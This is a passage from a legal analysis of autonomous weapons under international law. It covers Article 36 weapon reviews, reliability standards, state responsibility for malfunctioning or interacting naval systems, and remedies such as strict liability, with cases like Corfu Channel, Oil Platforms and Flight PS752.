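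A sensible compromise would be for headquarters to approve a range of updates and a fixed set of tests in advance. A unit could then retrain its weapons to recognise disguised tanks, as long as the new version still ignored trucks, buses and tractors. Any change that added a new kind of target would go back to headquarters. Ukraine faces similar problems because many small groups there develop and modify weapons. The ICRC brought lawyers, military practitioners and engineers together in Kyiv in April 2026 to discuss how to review such weapons, according to HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026).

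Weapons that keep learning after activation are a more serious problem. The ICRC holds that a state must conduct a new review if learning affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets. But the change may happen during an attack, long before a reviewer can examine it. Periodic reviews would eventually find such changes, but the weapon would operate with them unreviewed until then. Letting the swarm record data at sea but learn from it only in port would be much safer, because testers could check the new version before the next voyage.

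An enemy can also change the outcome of an encounter by updating its own software, which would make the navy's swarm behave differently without any change to the swarm's code. Because the weapon is not new, Article 36 does not clearly require another review, even if the old tests no longer represent the encounters the swarm will have. The ICRC has recommended that states revisit a review when new evidence emerges after deployment, but as the group Article 36 notes, states are not obliged to.

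### How reliable a weapon must be to be lawful

Some malfunctions have no legal significance. If one interceptor in 20 fails to take off, the navy has a poor weapon, but the failures do not endanger civilians. Buchan distinguishes a legal review from a technical review of a weapon's efficiency, and Article 36 does not require the technical review.

A malfunction that makes the swarm attack airliners is a legal matter because the law prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. The ICRC therefore holds that a weapon must select targets reliably to be lawful. Boulanin also wants reviewers to check whether failure rates are acceptable and whether people can foresee the consequences of losing control.

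The law does not specify how often a weapon must recognise the correct target. Boulanin asks whether 80 percent of the time would be enough, and concludes that it depends on the target, the weapon's effects and the surroundings. The weapon might be lawful if the other 20 percent are missed shots that fall into an empty sea, but almost certainly not if they are attacks on fishing boats. One possible standard is that the machine should do at least as well as a trained person at the same task, but there may be no fair comparison for a defence that works faster than any person.

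The risk of a harmful malfunction must therefore be low enough for the weapon to distinguish its targets in the setting where the navy will use it. Engineers and commanders judge reliability beyond that requirement. Both could miss many interaction effects, because no component has failed and each state's weapon may be attacking only lawful targets.

### Whether national reviews are enough

Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that reviews are a "critical mechanism" if states do them properly. States can use them to reject inherently unlawful weapons and to restrict other weapons where those weapons cannot predictably and reliably comply with IHL. They concede that few states have much experience with reviews and that no standard methods exist. Copeland's functional review shows how a state could adapt its procedure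 without waiting for a treaty, and the worked example suggests that such a review could lead to strict and useful conditions.

The group Article 36 argued in 2016 that national reviews were insufficient for autonomous weapons. Only a state considering a weapon reviews it, and other states have no formal way to object, even though their people may suffer the consequences. Reviewers also apply different bodies of law and tend to read the rules narrowly. The group saw no evidence that reviews had stopped states from adopting problematic weapons. This last point is weaker than it seems, because secrecy would hide rejected weapons as well as careless approvals.

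The ICRC expects a rigorous review to produce many of the limits it wants. It does not consider reviews a substitute for international rules, because states disagree about what existing law requires.

Copeland's argument is persuasive for a single weapon, or for several belonging to one state. A careful reviewer with good test data could make the swarm considerably safer. The group's argument is stronger for an encounter between two states. Both states' reviewers could do excellent work without learning how the patrol boats in the strait would provoke each other. A treaty requiring override would not give them that information either.

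### Proposals to improve reviews

Governments have made the most progress on sharing their review practices. Australia organised expert meetings in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and a third in Geneva in March 2025, where officials described how their countries review autonomous weapons, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). These exchanges can help a state set up a review procedure or ask better questions. They are much less useful for learning how a neighbour's weapon behaves, because officials can describe a procedure without revealing any results.

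Shared test methods could achieve more. Boulanin suggests that allies develop them together to reduce costs, though states may withhold results to protect secrets or avoid liability. The two frigates' navies could agree that neither navy will approve an interceptor until it has flown alongside the other's in a joint trial. They would need to share only what happened in the trial, not their source code.

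Rivals are unlikely to hold joint trials, but they could agree on a test for a specific rule, such as holding course and speed near a foreign vessel, and let observers watch the tests of each side's boats. The results would be only modest evidence, but each navy would learn more from them than from the other's secret review.

Staged reviews seem the most useful proposal for a single state. Copeland describes three stages, in which lawyers advise the designers early on, decide whether the weapon is legal before it is used, and monitor it in service. Australia has added a functional review to its guide, and Copeland wrote in March 2024 that Australia would try it out over the next 12 to 24 months. An override or a range limit is probably easiest to add in the early stage, because engineers can still change the design.

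The group Article 36 drew on the regulation of medicines, pesticides and nuclear power to suggest that new evidence of harm should automatically trigger another review and that independent bodies should help enforce compliance. A navy could apply the first idea by sending its reviewers a recording of every encounter with an unfamiliar autonomous system, including near misses. The reviewers could then reopen an approval when an enemy's drones began to behave differently, even if the navy's own swarm had not changed. The new review would come too late for the first such encounter, so the conditions of the original approval would have to be strict enough to cover it.

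## Which state is responsible when autonomous systems malfunction or interact

If override, testing and review all fail to prevent an accident, the main rules for deciding which state is responsible are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The Commission is a United Nations body of lawyers that sets down and develops international law. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them widely. Under the articles, a weapon's behaviour is fairly easy to attribute to the state whose forces used it. Proving that the state broke a rule is much harder, and if both states took reasonable care before their systems clashed, the victims may not be entitled to anything from either.

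### The test in the 2001 articles

Under the articles, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches its international obligations, unless a defence applies, such as force majeure, which covers some events outside its control. A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct and make full reparation for the injury it caused, often by paying compensation.

There is no general requirement to prove that the state meant to cause harm or was careless, because the standard depends on the obligation. A state that has promised to keep its drones out of a neighbour's waters can break that promise by accident, but if it has promised only to take care, an accident alone is not a breach.

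The articles cover only wrongful conduct. A state may have to pay for harm it caused lawfully, but only if another rule, such as one in a treaty, requires it.

### Why attribution is usually easy

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The International Law Commission regards this as an example of a general rule, so states outside the Protocol cannot easily avoid it. The rule covers soldiers who disobey orders. In one case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, and shot him in their barracks. Mexico was responsible because the officers had used their official position and the means that came with it. A state therefore cannot escape responsibility by showing that a naval officer activated a weapon against standing orders.

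The Commission requires an act of state to involve some action or omission by a human being. People designed the weapon, approved it, and switched it on in a particular place, so a claim can rest on any of those decisions even though the weapon is not a "person". Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, similarly argues that military AI may complicate individual guilt but raises no unique problem for state responsibility.

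Attribution is harder when a state gives autonomous weapons to an armed group. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that American money and supplies did not make every act of the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, an act of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations occurred. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted "overall control" of a group as sufficient. An article in Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), a journal on humanitarian aid, favors the overall control test for AI, because opaque algorithms make it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a particular violation. That test could help the victims of a state's proxies, but it would make no difference to an encounter between two navies, where attribution is already clear.

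### Why breach is hard to prove

On a narrow reading of the rule of distinction, a state breaks it only if its forces intended to attack civilians or civilian objects. If a commander uses a weapon to attack patrol boats and it misidentifies a trawler as one, there is no breach, because the commander did not intend to attack a civilian vessel. On a broader reading, the state broke the rule because its weapon attacked a civilian vessel, regardless of intent. Pacholska traces the difficulty to an uncertainty, much older than AI, about the effect of mistakes in IHL. The broader reading would give victims a simpler claim, but it would also make states responsible for honest mistakes that many governments regard as lawful.

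Victims may have a better chance with claims under rules that require care, such as the duties to take feasible precautions, to review new weapons, and to "ensure respect" for IHL. These claims depend on what the state did or failed to do before and during the attack, and do not require proof that anyone wanted to hit a civilian.

The best precedent concerns mines, which the ICRC counts as rudimentary autonomous weapons. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters. Albania had not laid the mines, but the ICJ held it responsible because it must have known about them and did not warn the ships. The Court awarded Britain the full £843,947 it claimed. A state that knows its autonomous boats react dangerously to fast vessels, and fails to warn shipping in its waters, could be held responsible on similar grounds. The precedent applies less clearly on the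 high seas, because Albania's duty arose from its control of the channel.

### A clash between a patrol drone and a ship's defences

Suppose states A and B, both parties to Additional Protocol I, are at war. A's armed patrol drone flies towards any unidentified warship to inspect it. B's warship has a defence system that fires on anything approaching quickly. The drone approaches, the ship's system fires and misses, and the drone fires back as its designers intended. One of the ship's next interceptors misses the drone and hits a merchant vessel from neutral state C, killing several sailors and causing losses of $30 million.

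Attribution is simple because each navy used its own weapon. But both weapons targeted military objectives, so C will struggle to show a breach of distinction. C would need evidence of carelessness, such as B's officer activating the system in a busy shipping lane without checking the radar. If the officers on both sides checked the traffic, set sensible limits and had no reason to expect this reaction, C may have no claim.

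If only B was careless, it owes C the full $30 million, even though A's drone helped to cause the exchange. The Commission found that international practice does not reduce compensation when something else also contributed to the harm. But C might receive less if its own vessel had ignored a published warning, and B would not pay for any damage that C's lawyers could trace separately to A's missile.

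If both states were careless, each is responsible for its own breach. C can claim from either or both, but cannot collect more than $30 million in total. A state that pays the whole sum might seek a contribution from the other, though the articles do not settle whether it would succeed.

#### A software fault

Now suppose a programming error makes A's drone keep firing after the ship's system has stopped, and one of its shots hits the merchant vessel. The shots are still attributable to A, but the error alone does not prove a breach. If ordinary testing would have revealed the error, A probably failed to take feasible precautions and owes C the $30 million. B owes nothing unless it was careless too. If careful testers could not have found the error, C may again receive nothing.

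A might plead force majeure. This defence requires an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that made it materially impossible to comply with the obligation. A state cannot use it if its own neglect caused the situation, even if the injury was accidental. In 1906 a bullet from a French warship's rifle practice fatally wounded an American officer on the USS Chattanooga, which was entering a Chinese harbour. The United States argued that the French should have stopped firing when the ship came into the line of fire, and it obtained reparation. A fault in A's own software seems much more like that accident than like a storm or another event outside A's control.

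The plea would be more plausible if hackers had taken over the drone by a method that A could not reasonably have foreseen. Even then, the plea might not help A much. If A owed only a duty of care and met it, A committed no breach and needs no defence. If A was careless, that will usually rule out the defence.

#### An override that nobody used

In another version, B's operator sees the merchant vessel on the display 30 seconds before the fatal launch and has a working cancel button, but does not press it. A state can breach an obligation by failing to act. If the danger to the vessel was clear, B probably broke its duty to cancel the attack and is responsible for the whole loss, even though the operator ignored an order to stop.

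If the operator had only three seconds, cancelling was probably not feasible. C would then have to criticise the earlier decision to switch on the system among merchant ships.

B cannot rely on force majeure, because the operator had a choice. B might instead plead distress, which can excuse an act that was the only reasonable way to save lives in someone's care. That defence is unavailable if the act was likely to create an equal or greater danger, so it would be weak if the operator could see a crowded ferry behind the drone.

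#### A missing override

Suppose instead that one of the drone's missiles hits the merchant vessel, and that A built the drone without a way to recall it. No treaty expressly requires human override, and the CCW talks have not produced such a requirement. C could argue that A had a duty to choose a drone with an override if one was feasible, which is close to the ICRC's reading of the law. A would reply that states have never agreed to that reading.

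C would also have to prove that an override would have made a difference. If the whole exchange lasted four seconds, no operator could have stopped it, so the lack of an override did not cause the loss. C's claim is much stronger if the exchange lasted two minutes.

State A could not plead force majeure on the ground that the drone was impossible to stop, because A designed it that way. An arbitral tribunal rejected a similar plea from Burundi, whose supposed impossibility resulted from its own decision. If A's breach caused the loss, A owes the full amount. State B shares responsibility only if it also committed a breach, for example by activating its defences without looking for civilian traffic.

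#### A review that ignored such encounters

Finally, suppose A's lawyers reviewed the drone but never considered how it would behave near an automatic defence system. If expected use includes such encounters, as the better reading of Article 36 suggests, A breached its duty to review the weapon. The breach occurred before anyone fired. A state can be responsible for failing to carry out a duty even if no harm follows, so C could demand that A stop using the drone until it has reviewed it properly.

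Compensation is harder to obtain, because C must show that a proper review would have prevented the loss. C's case would be stronger if A's reviewers normally impose a minimum distance from foreign warships but overlooked this drone. If neither state considered such encounters, each has committed its own breach, and C could claim against both. Neither state could plead force majeure, since nothing prevented their lawyers from asking about automatic defences.

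A favourable review would not protect A or B either. Under the articles, a state cannot excuse a breach of international law by showing that its conduct was lawful under its own rules.

### Whether an unintended strike permits self-defence

If A and B had been at peace, B might have wanted to do more than seek compensation. The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence if an "armed attack" occurs. The nearest guidance on accidents comes from the Oil Platforms case, which arose from attacks on shipping during the Iran-Iraq War.

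According to the Court's own summary, *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, in October 1987. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms three days later. In April 1988 a mine damaged the American warship Samuel B. Roberts, injuring ten sailors, and the United States attacked more platforms.

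The International Court of Justice (2003) rejected the American claim of self-defence. It was not satisfied that Iran had fired the missile or laid the mine. It also noted that the missile had allegedly come from more than 100 kilometres away, so it could not have been aimed at the particular tanker it hit. The Court found no proof that another mine, which struck the tanker Bridgeton, had been laid with the "specific intention of harming that ship" or other American vessels. Even taken together, the incidents before the first American attack did not amount to an armed attack on the United States.

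The Court did not rule that an accident can never be an armed attack. Somebody had fired the missile and laid the mines on purpose, and the Court was considering whether they had aimed at the United States, so it did not have to decide what happens when a weapon fires because of a software fault. It also left open the possibility that mining a single warship could justify self-defence.

If judges applied the Court's reasoning about the missile broadly to autonomous weapons, a state could release such weapons in a crowded strait and then say that it had chosen only a category of target and had not aimed at anyone in particular. A sensible limit would be to look at the weapon's target profile. If the profile matches only state B's class of warship, state A has aimed at B, even if it did not choose the individual ship.

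If the malfunction is real, B is probably entitled to stop the drone that is firing at its crew, but not to bomb A's drone base the next day. The Court's other requirements, that force in self-defence be necessary and proportionate, support this. Once the drone is destroyed, another strike may not be necessary. In 1988 the American operation destroyed two Iranian frigates, other vessels and aircraft, and platforms. The Court considered this disproportionate to a mine that had damaged one ship without killing anyone.

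Governments may find this standard too strict, because B has minutes to decide whether A is lying about a malfunction, while judges can take years to do so. Yet the Court called the test of necessity "strict and objective", with no margin of discretion for the state that uses force. B could test A's explanation by asking A to ground its other drones of the same type.

In the Oil Platforms case, the Court rejected both Iran's claim for compensation and the American counter-claim because neither state had proved a breach of the trade treaty that gave the Court its jurisdiction. A state that loses the argument about self-defence may therefore still not have to pay compensation.

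### Two airliners shot down by mistake

Courts have not yet ruled on a clash between autonomous weapons. Two mistaken shootdowns of airliners give some idea of what governments do after such an accident, although people decided to fire in both cases.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf after its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. All 290 people on board died. The United States expressed regret but did not accept legal liability. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and the two countries reached a "full and final settlement" in February 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims, whose families had waited more than seven years. Because the case was settled before the Court could rule on the merits, there was no judgment on whether a mistake of this kind is unlawful.

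On 8 January 2020 Iranian forces, on alert for a possible American attack, fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 soon after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Three days later, Iran's military announced that it had shot the airliner down unintentionally because of human error. According to Iran's *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2025), the forces had misidentified the aircraft and fired without the authorisation that military rules required. The missing authorisation does not weaken the attribution of the shooting to Iran, but Iran denies that it breached any treaty.

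Iran's government said in December 2020 that it would pay $150,000 for each victim, though it is unclear how much it has paid. In April 2023 an Iranian court sentenced ten military personnel. The victims' countries called the trial a "sham", according to the Kyiv Independent's *Iran files UN court case against Ukraine, Canada, Sweden and UK*.

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom are pursuing Iran under two treaties:

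- **The 1971 Montreal Convention.** In July 2023 the four states sued Iran at the ICJ. They argue that it failed to take "all practicable measures" to prevent the shootdown, as the UK government's *Flight PS752* explains. Schmitz (2023), in *Canada seeks reparations at International Court of Justice for Iran’s downing*, reports that they want reparations for the families and a public acknowledgement of wrongdoing. Iran objected to the Court's jurisdiction on 16 January 2025, according to the International Court of Justice's *Aerial Incident of 8 January 2020* (2025). The four states replied that May.
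- **The Chicago Convention.** In January 2024 the same states complained to the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. They rely on Article 3 bis, which bans the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The council rejected Iran's objections in March 2025 by 21 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions. Iran appealed to the ICJ a month later, which paused the ICAO case. The four states filed their response to the appeal on 27 March 2026, Interfax-Ukraine (2026) reported.

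That response is also the latest step that the victims' families list for the dispute in PS752 Justice's *The Case Timeline*. Neither case appears to have produced a ruling on the merits by early December 2026, almost seven years after the shootdown.

The Montreal Convention claim depends partly on how much care Iran took. The Article 3 bis claim could be simpler, because the states argue that Iran used weapons against an airliner and that its mistake is no excuse. If that argument succeeds, victims of an autonomous air defence system could use it without proving how the system's software failed. The ruling would be less useful to the sailors on C's merchant vessel, because Article 3 bis protects only aircraft.

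### Competing remedies

#### Responsibility for lack of care

Lawyers could try to apply the existing rules more broadly. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (Boutin, 2023) examines wrongful use of the technology and earlier failures. According to a summary by the Asser Institute, a legal research centre in The Hague, these include a state's failure to ensure, when developing or buying a system, that it complies with international law. A state may also be responsible in connection with the conduct of another state or a private company, which could matter if A had bought its drone abroad.

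This approach needs no new treaty, and it rewards states that test their weapons properly. Its main weakness is that nobody has defined how much testing is enough. States might gradually create a standard through practice. If most navies tested recall commands under jamming, a navy that skipped the test would find it harder to claim it had taken care. But C would still receive nothing if A and B had both met the standard.

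#### Strict liability and war torts

*War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) considers an autonomous weapon that sinks a cruise ship or destroys a village although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. No one could then be criminally liable under existing international law. Crootof proposes separate rules that would make states liable for unintended wrongs. Industrial accidents in the nineteenth century similarly encouraged the growth of modern tort law, the law on compensation for injuries. These "war torts" would complement criminal law, so a commander who used a weapon recklessly could still face prosecution.

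Under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove carelessness. States have already accepted strict liability in some situations under the convention on damage from space objects. If two states' objects collide and harm a third state, that state can claim full compensation from either of them. The two states then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish who was at fault.

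The table shows what C might recover for its $30 million loss if A and B accepted strict liability with the same method of sharing.

| What C can show | Existing law | Strict liability on the space model |
|---|---|---|
| Both states took care and their systems worked as designed | Probably nothing | $30 million from either, with A and B paying $15 million each in the end |
| A missed a fault that ordinary testing would have found | $30 million from A | $30 million from either, with A bearing most or all of it |
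| B's operator had time to cancel but did not | $30 million from B | $30 million from either, with B bearing most or all of it |
| Both states' weapons caused the loss, but their logs are secret | Probably nothing | $30 million from either, with A and B paying $15 million each in the end |

A serious objection to strict liability is that it would treat similar harm differently. If an artillery shell lands on a fishing boat despite every precaution, the army that fired it may owe nothing. An autonomous weapon that makes the same mistake half as often would be more expensive to use, because the state would be liable for each mistake. A government might then choose the artillery, and more civilians would die. Supporters could answer that a state that chooses to use a weapon without knowing its exact target should pay for the resulting harm. They could also limit strict liability to strikes on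 the wrong target and harm to neutral states, leaving out the expected side effects of a lawful attack.

Having to pay seems unlikely to make states more careless, as some may fear, because a state that now pays nothing has even less reason to be careful. A stronger objection is that the states building these weapons might not agree to pay, since the United States and Russia resisted much weaker obligations in the CCW talks.

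Strict liability also does not guarantee full payment. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, crashed in Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada based its claim partly on international agreements and settled in 1981 for 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what it had claimed. The Soviet Union described the payment as ex gratia, meaning that it did not accept a legal duty to pay.

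#### Compensation without admission

Payments of this kind are common. The United States paid $4.5 million for the people killed and injured when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Iraq paid $27 million after one of its aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, killing 37 sailors. Iraq's payment was about $730,000 per death, roughly three times what the United States later paid per Iranian victim of Flight 655. Without an agreed scale, the amount probably depends as much on relations between the two governments as on the loss.

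A government that pays without admitting responsibility can avoid risking a legal precedent or blaming its own forces. When ICAO's council considered Flight 752, Brazil argued that demanding an admission of responsibility before negotiations begin is hard to reconcile with genuine negotiation. An early payment could also calm a crisis after an accident between autonomous systems, when neither side may understand at first what happened.

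But compensation alone leaves the accident unexplained and does not prevent another. The families of the victims of Flight 752 have spent years asking for an independent inquiry. States could partly meet such demands by combining a payment with a joint technical report that assigns no blame. This would work well for accidents caused by two systems interacting, since both navies could change how their systems react without either admitting that its weapon was defective.

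### Proof when both states keep their logs secret

The injured state normally has to provide evidence for any claim that depends on carelessness. In the Oil Platforms case, the United States showed that mines found near the damaged warship had serial numbers matching other Iranian mines. The ICJ called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", because Iraq had been laying mines too.

C might be able to tell from the wreckage whose interceptor hit its vessel, but not why the weapon fired, which software version it was running, or whether anyone sent a stop command. That information is in the logs of A and B, which may also reveal the range of their sensors and the tactics of their ships. Each state could publish only a few seconds that make the other look like the aggressor. Even if both states release their full, unaltered logs, the records may conflict. If the whole exchange lasts four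 seconds and the two navies' clocks differ by three, the records may not show who fired first.

Courts have some ways to deal with missing evidence, but they have used them cautiously. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ allowed Britain to rely more freely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the area where the mines lay. But when Britain refused to hand over naval orders that it considered secret, the Court declined to draw any adverse conclusion. A state that withholds its logs today could cite that part of the judgment.

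A tribunal went further in the Zafiro case, which concerned damage to British property in the Philippines. It found that the Chinese crew of an American vessel had caused a substantial part of the damage and unknown people had caused some of it, but Britain could not prove who had caused which part. The tribunal held the United States liable for the whole but refused to award interest. Under a similar rule, C would still have to prove that A was careless and that this contributed to C's loss, but A would then have to show which part of the damage it had not caused.

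States could agree to presume that a state was careless if it refuses to show its logs to an independent expert. Governments would object that even one outsider could leak military secrets. To reduce that risk, the expert could inspect only the log entries from the minutes around the accident and publish only the conclusions. Each navy could also give the expert a cryptographic fingerprint of its log within hours of the accident. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the log's contents, but the expert could use it to detect any later change. The expert could not use it to detect falsification that took place before the navy sent the fingerprint.

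The dispute over Flight 752 suggests that such arrangements are easier to make before an accident than after one. The four states accuse Iran of withholding evidence and failing to conduct a fair and transparent investigation, according to VOA News' *Four Countries Ask International Court to Hold Iran Responsible for Airliner Downing* (2023). In March 2026 ICAO's council adopted rules on conflicts of interest in air accident investigations, effective November 2028. Navies have no comparable rules for incidents between autonomous weapons. Two rival states could include such rules in an incidents agreement, along with a duty to keep synchronised logs and preserve them after any exchange of fire.
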